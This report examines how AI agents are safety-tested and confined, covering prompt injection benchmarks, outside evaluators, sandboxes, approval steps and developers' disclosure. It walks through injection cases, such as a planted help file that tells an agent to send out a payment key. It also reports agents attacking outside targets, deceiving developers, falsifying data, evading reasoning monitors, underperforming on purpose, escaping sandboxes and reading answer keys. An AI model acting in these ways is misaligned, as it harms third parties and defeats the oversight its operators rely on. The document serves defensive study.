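AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, is a widely used test with a published set of attacks. It has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging software, and 629 test cases that combine such tasks with planted instructions. Everyone can run the same attacks, which makes it easy to compare models, and researchers can also add their own.

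In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute tested how easily an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be hijacked. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack that the institute's testers developed against that agent succeeded 81% of the time. The 11% rate was therefore due more to weak attacks than to the agent's robustness.

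In 2025, researchers tested 12 recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, tuning their attacks to each one. The attacks bypassed most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the papers introducing them had reported attack success rates near zero. A developer who tests a defence only against older attacks therefore learns little about how well it would work against an attacker who has studied it.

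Developers now use both fixed tests and automated attackers. Gray Swan tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, on a benchmark with 19 fixed scenarios. It also ran an automated attacker that had up to 200 attempts in coding tasks, according to *Gray Swan*, a page of third-party notes on Anthropic's tests. OpenAI has retired two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models resist nearly all the attacks in them.

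Public competitions can recruit many human attackers, who are still inventive. Gray Swan organised one with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute), and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Participants had to hijack an agent without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final answer. They made over 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios in coding, computer use and other tool use, and at least some attacks succeeded against every model. The concealment makes this result more worrying, because most users read only the answer and not the record of the agent's steps.

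Saved attacks from such competitions became a benchmark on which Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported results:

| Model | Attack success rate after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

Each company's improvement is clear, but the ranking between companies is less certain because they may have selected different attacks and used different safeguards. The saved attacks are also a fixed set. The 1,810 that OpenAI used were written before Astra's release, so they cannot exploit weaknesses unique to it.

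Opus 5 resisted every prompt injection attack across 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder reported that it may have solved the problem in browsers. The result is remarkable given that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3%, and attackers will now design attacks specifically for Opus 5.

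### Tests of the model and tests of the product

Some of these figures describe a model, and others describe a product that contains it. Anthropic, for example, sells one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available to approved organisations. A test of Mythos can therefore reveal abilities that most Fable users could not easily reach.

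Safeguards can change the result a great deal. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, from the same notes on Anthropic's card, gives browser results with and without the company's additional protections:

| Model | Attack success rate without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0.00% |

A company that runs Opus 4.6 in its own browser tool without equivalent protections would see results much closer to the first column than the second. The choice of product matters less with Mythos Preview, because the model itself resisted all but one of 148 attacks. The product also affects how models respond to harmful requests. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat service improved Opus 5's responses compared with access through the API, where customers supply their own instructions.

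Safeguards can also add a weakness. Fable's safeguards sometimes hand a request to another model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on this fallback model. The safeguards also lowered Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A buyer who reads only the main model's results could misjudge how safe and capable the product is.

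Other flaws are in the ordinary software around the model. In 2025 CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent that a test of the model alone could not have revealed. Combined with prompt injection, they could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent had access to during a session. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day and described the case in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025).

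OpenAI tests many behaviours without production safeguards to see whether the model itself behaves well. This is useful because safeguards can fail, but buyers also need tests of the finished agent. In late September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's card about "dots", its new always-on agents that run on the model. An always-on agent has more chances to read hostile text and make mistakes than one that answers a single request, even if both use the same model.

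### Outside evaluators

Developers decide what to test in their own models and have products to sell, so they also bring in outside evaluators. One example is the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra, which, like OpenAI's test with the planted target, used very hard cybersecurity problems. In the Institute's test, the agent appeared to have internet access that someone had left on by accident, and earlier attempts had failed.

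OpenAI had seen no attacks on its planted target, but in the Institute's simulation, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project, invented identities to deceive the project's developers and built trust with legitimate contributions. Everything in this test was simulated, but in a July 2026 test, agents from the Institute's evaluations reached real projects.

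When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, the figure fell to 2 of 500. Deployers can easily do the same by telling an agent what is out of bounds. This protection is incomplete, because in a subset of runs that the Institute examined, Astra considered the limits of its task every time and still often overstepped them. It frequently asked for permission, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

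Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of those days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo does not regard the low rate as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because it had so little time for testing.

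In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators longer and closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes placing six METR staff at the company, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) covers agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, testing GPT-6 Astra | Three days with a near-final model, two of them with its chain of thought | Summary in OpenAI's system card |
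| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access like that of employees | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | More limited rights than METR |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Within a scope agreed with each organisation | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

With access like an employee's, METR should be able to see how a company trains and uses its models, which it cannot learn from three days with a finished model. The right to publish is equally important, because an evaluator whose findings appear only in the developer's own report depends on the developer to include unfavorable ones.

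Redaction is reasonable in principle, since a report on a security flaw could help attackers. But readers cannot judge whether a redaction protected the public or the company unless someone independent describes what was removed. Delays are also a problem, because a finding published a month after release comes too late for customers already using the agent.

None of the terms above gives an outside evaluator the power to delay a release. Anthropic compares METR's staff to examiners who work inside a bank, but bank examiners belong to a regulator that can restrict what the bank does. The developer can choose to delay a release, and publication can embarrass it into doing so. OpenAI requires a model to pass a set of alignment tests before wider use inside the company, but it uses its own tests and makes the decision itself.

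A dispute over Mythos 5.2 shows a limit of outside evaluation. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Days later, Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz strongly objects to that decision. METR's estimate did not settle the dispute, because Anthropic both sets the threshold and applies it.

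Outside testing has its own risks. The Institute switches off developers' cyber classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests, to measure what a model can do without them. The software developer Willison notes that the tests that led to the July incident combined this with open internet access, and finds it unsurprising that agents attacked real targets. Evaluators who are given better access therefore also need to confine what they test.

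### Models that recognise tests

A safety test is informative only if the agent would behave the same way in real use. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a model that behaved well only under observation would pass. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 50.6% of Apollo's runs. At a slightly lower setting the share was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's November card, GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

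A model may recognise that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. OpenAI separates "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, from "oversight gaming", in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Another model reads the chain of thought and decides which of the two occurred. OpenAI acknowledges that this method interprets the model's reasoning and cannot establish what caused the behaviour.

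One response is to make tests more realistic. When OpenAI replayed past Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs. That was far below Apollo's figures but well above the 0.76% in the original work, though several models had produced that work. OpenAI also asked a model to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones. The model chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

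OpenAI then removed all the tasks in which either model had shown awareness of being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that Astra scored well only in the runs where it mentioned a test. It does not rule out awareness that did not appear in the model's written reasoning, which Mowshowitz argues GPT-6 Astra already had.

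Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because an agent that believes its environment is simulated may act carelessly, expecting no real harm. Astra often considered that the Institute's cybersecurity test might be a simulation, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacks outsiders only when it correctly concludes that they are fake, the 12% figure is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. The Institute is running further experiments to find out. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped their limits, so an agent's belief that nothing is real offers little protection against real harm.

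Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes. The company's card for Fable 5.2 covers statements by the model that show it is aware of graders, as well as tests of the model's internal workings.

Methods that do not rely on the model's words will probably become more important, because the chain of thought is becoming a less reliable record of a model's reasoning. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote much less of it, which occasionally let it escape detection. When OpenAI asked it to underperform in tests, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitors in some tests. Mowshowitz sees no sign of a plan to fix this. In September OpenAI had listed several lines of research, including monitors that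 read a model's internal activity, but it was uncertain whether they would work.

For these reasons, the similar scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are weaker evidence of similar safety than they seem. Mowshowitz takes them as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because more capable models need to be safer and tests become more misleading as models grow more aware of being tested. The scores don't justify that conclusion, but they don't refute it either. Comparing them with behaviour in real use would be more informative. OpenAI has begun to collect the data for this, and has monitored all outside use in which the model calls tools since Astra's release.

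## Sandboxes, permissions and human approval

No safety test can show that an agent will never misbehave, so developers also limit the damage it could do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls this possible damage the "blast radius". The company limits it by having a person approve the agent's actions or by using technical barriers to block some actions. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but they are better at finding ways around restrictions. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

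### What each layer stops

Developers can run an agent's commands in a container, a closed-off part of a computer that normally shares the core of the operating system with other programs. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so it is harder to break out of but slower to start. An operating-system sandbox is a lighter option that restricts each command the agent runs on the user's own computer. Other controls limit what the agent can do inside these environments.

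| Layer | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Container or virtual machine | Access to the rest of the computer | Damage to anything inside, and to connected accounts |
| File limits | Reading or changing files outside chosen folders | Damage within those folders |
| List of permitted network addresses | Contact with any other address | Misuse of services at the permitted addresses |
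| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Use of an account beyond the task or after it ends | Misuse of whatever the credential permits until it expires |
| Separate test system | Changes to live data during trials | Everything, once the agent has live access |
| Reversible actions | Permanent loss from mistakes that someone notices | Leaks, payments and sent messages |

A user can share a folder with Claude Cowork as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. The user's passwords stay outside Cowork's virtual machine. The agent instead uses a temporary key for that session, which the company can cancel without affecting the user's own login.

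A separate test system helps only if the agent can't reach the live one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists attempts to restructure a live database among past errors by the company's agents. Agents also sometimes mistake a shared system for a test copy. Giving the agent a password that works only on the test system keeps it out of the live one more reliably than telling it to be careful.

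Each layer also covers some failures that the others miss. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the user had switched off the sandbox, and the agent mistakenly deleted the user's home folder while trying to set up a temporary one. The sandbox would normally have blocked the deletion, because the home folder is outside the project. Version control, which stores earlier versions of a project, would have restored only the files that the user had saved to it.

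### A malicious instruction in a project file

Suppose a programmer at the shop asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in the refund software. An attacker has added a help file to the project that tells agents to send the project's `.env` file to an outside address for checking. The `.env` file contains the key to the shop's payment system.

1. The agent opens the help file. In Claude Code's auto mode, a filter scans the text first and attaches a warning if it looks like an attack. The model may also recognise the trick and ignore it.
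2. The agent opens the `.env` file. A container doesn't prevent this, because the file is part of the project, so the shop has to block the file specifically. In Claude Code, a read block in the sandbox settings stops shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) but not the agent's own file-reading tool, which follows separate permission rules.
3. The agent may find only a placeholder in place of the key. On Linux, Claude Code can hide a key from sandboxed commands in this way and insert the real one only in requests to approved addresses.
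4. The agent prepares a command that sends the file. If the command needs approval, a person or a second model can refuse it, because nobody asked the agent to send secrets to a stranger.
5. The command runs. If the network is off, or the attacker's address is not on the permitted list, the request fails.
6. If the file does get out, the programmer can undo changes to the code but not the leak. The shop has to cancel the key. A key to a test payment system would have been worth little to the thief.

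Restricting an agent to a list of permitted network addresses fails if the attacker can use one of them. An outside party demonstrated this to Anthropic with Cowork, which must contact Anthropic's servers. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account. Anthropic now blocks requests to its servers that don't carry the session's own key. Even a short list of permitted addresses may allow too much, because an attacker may be able to use every service at each address.

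Users can also pass on an attack without knowing it. In February 2026, as part of a security exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send login credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. The request appeared to come from the user, so the model and a filter had little basis for rejecting it. Blocking access to the credentials file or the outside address would have prevented the transfer regardless of who made the request.

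Some project files can do harm before a model reads anything. Claude Code used to load a project's settings before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, and those settings could include a command that ran automatically. Anthropic received three reports of such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026, and Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before loading the settings.

### How current products confine agents

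Products differ most in what they restrict before the user changes any settings.

| Product | Where commands run | Default limits | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | User's computer | Sandbox off; a second model reviews riskier actions | Whatever the user can reach, if the action passes review |
| Codex, local | User's computer | Changes only in the project and temporary folders; network off | Project files |
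| Codex, cloud | OpenAI's containers | Offline while the agent works | The copy of the project |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Only shared folders and permitted addresses | Shared folders and connected services |
| ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI's computers | Approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout | Accounts the user has signed in to |
| OpenAI's platform for business agents | The business's choice | The business's choice | Depends on those choices |

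Claude Code and Codex do similar work, but their defaults are nearly opposite. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a local sandbox that is on by default, and Codex has to ask before going beyond its limits. Codex's web search also uses stored copies of pages by default, which reduces its exposure to newly planted text. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and on Windows it requires an added Linux system. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user or company has chosen a stricter setting.

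Claude Code's sandbox still lets commands read nearly every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials. The list of permitted network addresses starts empty, but Claude can ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. If the user has already approved that type of command, the retry runs without a new prompt. Companies can turn off these retries.

Anthropic's engineers recommend building barriers first and then influencing how the model behaves. But Claude Code relies by default on a second model's judgment and leaves its barrier, the sandbox, optional. A company that uses Claude Code for sensitive work should turn on both. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut approval prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, which is a measure of convenience and not of how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

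The cloud version of Codex handles credentials more strictly than either local product. It downloads the software the project needs, removes the project's secrets, and then starts the agent, which is offline by default. This suits work whose requirements are known in advance. If the agent needs another package partway through, it cannot download it unless the user has allowed internet access. OpenAI lets users do this for each project, with a list of permitted or forbidden sites.

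A browser agent needs internet access. Running it on the developer's computers protects the user's files, but not the email or shop account the user has signed in to. Its limits therefore have to apply to sites and actions. In Codex's browser feature, opening a new website can require approval, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. In Claude's Chrome extension, auto mode blocks actions that could send page contents or login details to a different site, according to Anthropic's documentation.

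OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends that businesses building their own agents use virtual machines, keep separate environments for users who must not share data, and allow outgoing traffic only to approved addresses. An agent built without these measures may be much less confined than Codex with its default settings.

OpenAI (2026), for example, has a stricter set-up for its own use of Codex. Employees must keep the sandbox on, with settings they can't override. The company blocks a public text-sharing site, requires approval for unfamiliar addresses and stores login credentials in the computer's protected storage. It also logs what the agent did and what the user asked for, so that its security team can tell a mistake from an attack.

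Strong isolation can interfere with this kind of monitoring. Companies' security software can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators have to collect event logs afterwards. Isolation also made Cowork less reliable. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so if it failed to start, the agent couldn't explain the problem. Anthropic then moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and kept only the commands inside.

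### How well people review an agent's actions

In Claude Code's manual mode, the user has to approve most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests in Anthropic's earlier data, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most requests are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading.

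Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with frequent prompts wearing down attention. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

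The testers had less at stake than developers at work, because the code and systems were not their own. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. These differences can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points. People are probably poor at spotting one dangerous command in a long series, even if the exact figure would differ in an ordinary office.

A person and a second model together would have done only slightly better than the second model alone. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the combined rate would have been 89.6%. If testers and auto mode had made independent mistakes, testers would have caught about 16. Commands that are hard for one reviewer to judge seem to be hard for the other as well.

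Frequent approval prompts also lead people to switch off protections. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all approvals. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had permanently approved every command that begins with "python". Python is a general-purpose programming language, so this permits almost anything. One user had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with no sandbox or approvals.

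### Automatic approval by a second model

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and started making it the default in August. Existing rules approve safe actions, such as reading files, and edits within the project folder go ahead without review. A second model, called the classifier, checks most other actions. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about any action it flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the second step cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

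The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. In the shop example, this means that neither the text of the malicious help file nor the explanations of an agent misled by it can affect the classifier's decision. But the classifier also lacks context. If an agent cancels job 123, the classifier may not be able to determine whether the agent looked up the number or made it up.

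OpenAI's version, Auto-review, covers only requests to go beyond the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer refused seven; the agent then found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, people would have had to answer all 720 requests.

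The share of dangerous actions that get through varies enormously from test to test:

| Reviewer | Test cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| People | Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 86.4% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The same commands | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% |
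| Claude Code auto mode | Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Risky actions in 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections of three types | 0.7% |

The 17% is more informative about everyday mistakes than the results on artificial attacks, but with only 52 cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change doesn't authorise overwriting history shared with colleagues.

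Vague requests also explain much of the 81%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent study that deliberately used ambiguous instructions for tasks such as deleting old branches or cancelling a job. Some risky actions went unchecked because Claude Code doesn't send edits inside the project folder to the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70% of the risky actions that did reach it. The researchers used another Claude model to label actions as risky, with some human checking, and people could reasonably disagree about many of these cases. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since. The study still gives users reason to be specific about what an agent may delete.

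Anthropic also commissioned the research company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models without it, so the test can't show how much auto mode adds. The effect of OpenAI's Auto-review was easier to measure. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

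Data from real use also favour auto mode, but less convincingly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on riskier systems.

Neither developer presents automatic approval as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead Auto-review, and they warn that an agent that hides its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. Review by a second model is clearly better than no approval step, and better than a tired person clicking through prompts, but an expert who carefully examines a few important actions may well do better still.

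### Approving each action or being able to step in

Approval in advance lets a person refuse an action before it does any harm, which later supervision can't do. This matters for payments, messages to customers and deletions of live data. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People also seem to use more judgment on larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its individual actions. Many of the plan rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but they show that users don't approve everything by reflex. Asking users to approve one plan may therefore be a more useful check than asking them to approve 50 of the commands that carry it out.

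The case for stepping in later is that someone who isn't answering prompts can watch the direction of the work. In the usage records, experienced Claude Code users let more actions run without approving each one, but they also interrupted more. This works only if the person notices a problem in time. An agent can send a file in less than a second, and nobody can closely watch five agents at once. Anthropic's engineers say users also need technical knowledge to notice when an agent is going off track, which is one reason Cowork relies on a virtual machine.

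The better method depends on whether the action can be undone. Suppose 3% of the shop's 2,000 weekly return requests involve a large sum or a new payment card. An employee who approves only those has 60 decisions a week and can consider each one properly. The agent can handle the rest under a daily spending limit, with a way for staff to stop it. A programmer can let the coding agent edit a copy of the refund software freely, then review the finished change before it goes live.

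### Realism and isolation in safety tests

In live use, a sandbox confines an agent doing ordinary work with its safeguards on, while in safety tests it may have to hold an agent with a dangerous assignment and some safeguards off. Testers can use fake customers and fake money, but a real attacker would have internet access, so a test without it may underestimate the danger. An artificial environment is also easier for the agent to recognise as a test.

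Two incidents in July 2026 show how this conflict can lead to harm outside the test. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests in an environment separate from the public internet, but agents could obtain software through a shared internal service. They exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet. They then got into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data, partly by using stolen credentials, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the outlet that the environment had this limited network access so that agents could install what they needed.

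The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, deliberately left internet access on, partly so that agents could download tools. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity task, 10 of which included unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. The agents didn't try to break out of their virtual machines or attack the Institute's own systems, but the open connection left people and organisations outside the Institute exposed.

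AISI discovered the agents' unauthorised activity only on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and acknowledges that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now plans to require a justification for internet access in each test, permit only specific connections, and monitor runs live with software that can block an action.

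Testers can also install the necessary tools before the agent starts, as Codex's cloud version does, or supply copies of websites. Both options make tests less realistic, since the agent can't fetch a tool that nobody expected it to need. A shared software service is another compromise, but after OpenAI's incident, testers should secure any such service as part of the barrier.

How much isolation a test needs also depends on the abilities it is meant to measure. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic's Mythos model escaped a sandbox during safety testing, gained internet access and used it to email a researcher. Testers can start with no network access, read the traces, and open individual connections only where a test needs them. However, good behaviour offline is limited evidence of how an agent will behave online, because an offline agent has no opportunity to attack outsiders.

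## What developers disclose about testing, and what the law requires

Most of the published safety tests and sandbox designs come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclose far more than most companies that sell agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index covers more developers. Staufer and colleagues chose 30 agents from 95 candidates and looked for 45 pieces of information, or fields, about each one, ranging from its price to the results of outside testing.

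### How the Index measures disclosure

Seven researchers each filled in certain fields for all the agents, to apply the same standard to every product. A second researcher reviewed each entry. They used only public material. They wrote "none found" when they found nothing, and "none" only when they could confirm that something did not exist.

The Index sent developers their draft entries on 12 December 2025 and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% of the companies replied, with substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. The deadline fell just after Christmas and New Year, so a company's silence is weak evidence that it agreed with its entry.

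The first edition of the AI Agent Index, from 2024, covered 67 agents in less depth and included more academic projects. Only nine of the 45 fields are unchanged, so it is hard to tell whether disclosure has improved. The index's *Further Details* page still lists the 2025 edition as current and invites corrections. That edition predates the 2026 system cards and OpenAI's withdrawal of ChatGPT Atlas, one of the 30 agents it covers.

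### What the developers disclosed

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries for the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 entries (8%). The share of safety entries without public information was highest for enterprise agents (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%).

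The 135 gaps are not all missing safety tests. One of the eight fields is for results on capability benchmarks, and another is for known incidents, where finding nothing may be good news. The counts for single items are easier to interpret:

| Publicly documented | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Compliance with a security or similar standard | 25 |
| A reward scheme or contact point for people who report security flaws | 18 |
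| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Any information on third-party testing | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card specific to the agent | 4 |

These counts depend on what the researchers accepted as an agent's own system card. They credit ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use with one each, but elsewhere in the same paper they name only ChatGPT Agent and the Gemini product. The entry for Claude Code may explain the difference, because it cites a section on the misuse of agents in the card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Claude Code could run on. A reader who counts only separate documents about the finished product would probably find two, not four.

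The data on third-party testing have a similar problem, because the Index records whether information exists but does not rate its quality. Seven agents have some information on such testing, but Staufer and colleagues describe it as documented for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. The information on the other four may be more limited, as with the test of HubSpot Breeze, for which the company published neither method nor results.

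### Three agents and who controls them

Staufer and colleagues examined one agent of each type in more detail. They picked agents that had attracted public interest, so the three cases illustrate differences between the types but don't prove that those differences hold generally.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the model | OpenAI | Mainly other developers | OpenAI |
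| Who sets up the agent | OpenAI | Perplexity | The customer, from HubSpot's templates |
| Where it works | OpenAI's computers and outside websites | The user's browser and outside websites | The customer's business data and tools |
| Approval | Required for sensitive steps | No approval once a task has started | Required by default, but agents with automatic triggers can run without it |
| Published safety tests of the agent | A system card | None found | A security test without results |

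OpenAI makes both ChatGPT Agent and its underlying model, so it could test them together for the agent's system card. ChatGPT Agent was also the only agent in the Index that cryptographically signed its requests to websites. A website can check the signature against a public key to confirm which agent sent the request.

Perplexity controls Comet's browser and scaffold, and it has published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection. It could therefore have tested Comet and published the results, even if another company made the model. Staufer and colleagues found no published results of such tests, although security researchers had reported several prompt injection flaws in Comet during 2025.

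HubSpot has a better excuse, because no single test would represent all the agents its customers build. But it could still test its own templates with their default settings, for example by giving a customer-service template simulated complaints, some with planted instructions. Customers would then have a starting point for their own tests.

Control over the model and the product therefore explains only part of the difference. OpenAI published a detailed card for ChatGPT Agent but disclosed less about AgentKit, its platform for businesses to build their own agents with the same models. AgentKit came with optional safeguards and little information on built-in ones.

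### What a missing document shows

If the Index has no entry for a company's safety tests, the company may have run none, or it may have kept the results private or shared them only with customers under a confidentiality agreement. The company may also rely on the model developer's tests, which the Index leaves out unless they concern the agent. Staufer and colleagues read documents in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed material in other languages.

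Summaries of the AI Agent Index sometimes make claims that its evidence can't establish. The paper reports that 23 agents have no third-party testing *information*, but the Index's home page states that 23 "have no third-party testing". The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes developers as withholding evidence of their safety practices, which implies that the evidence exists.

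At the end of 2025, a buyer who relied on public documents could not check how most of these agents behaved in safety tests. The developers of nine agents had published capability results, but often no comparable safety results. Some of them evidently had the staff and resources to test an agent and publish the results, so cost alone doesn't explain the gap well.

A well-documented agent is not necessarily safe. Claude Code was the only one of the 30 agents with information in all eight safety fields, and one of those entries records its use in a cyber espionage campaign. ChatGPT Agent has a system card, but US government testers still found two security holes in the agent. Well-documented agents also tend to be prominent and closely examined by outside researchers, so ranking agents by known incidents would penalise them for that scrutiny.

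### Security certification in place of behavioural tests

Enterprise vendors mostly treat safety as data security and compliance. Their certificates include SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. HubSpot also had an outside firm try to break into Breeze.

This approach has advantages for business software. A company that buys Breeze entrusts HubSpot with its customer records, and an auditor's report is a recognised way to check that HubSpot protects them. Breeze works mainly with internal databases and tools, which Staufer and colleagues call a "natural sandbox", and each customer can restrict its agent's tools and its users' roles. Only a shop can decide that its refunds above $200 need an employee's approval, and a permission that blocks larger refunds works even if the model reasons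 badly.

Staufer and colleagues object that none of this tests what the agent does. Suppose a shop's refund agent reads a product review containing an instruction to pay a stranger, and follows it. The agent has permission to issue refunds, the payment goes through the proper software, and the system logs it correctly. An auditor could find that every security control worked even though the money went to the wrong person. Staufer and colleagues compare the general pattern to "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level principles but only selected evidence.

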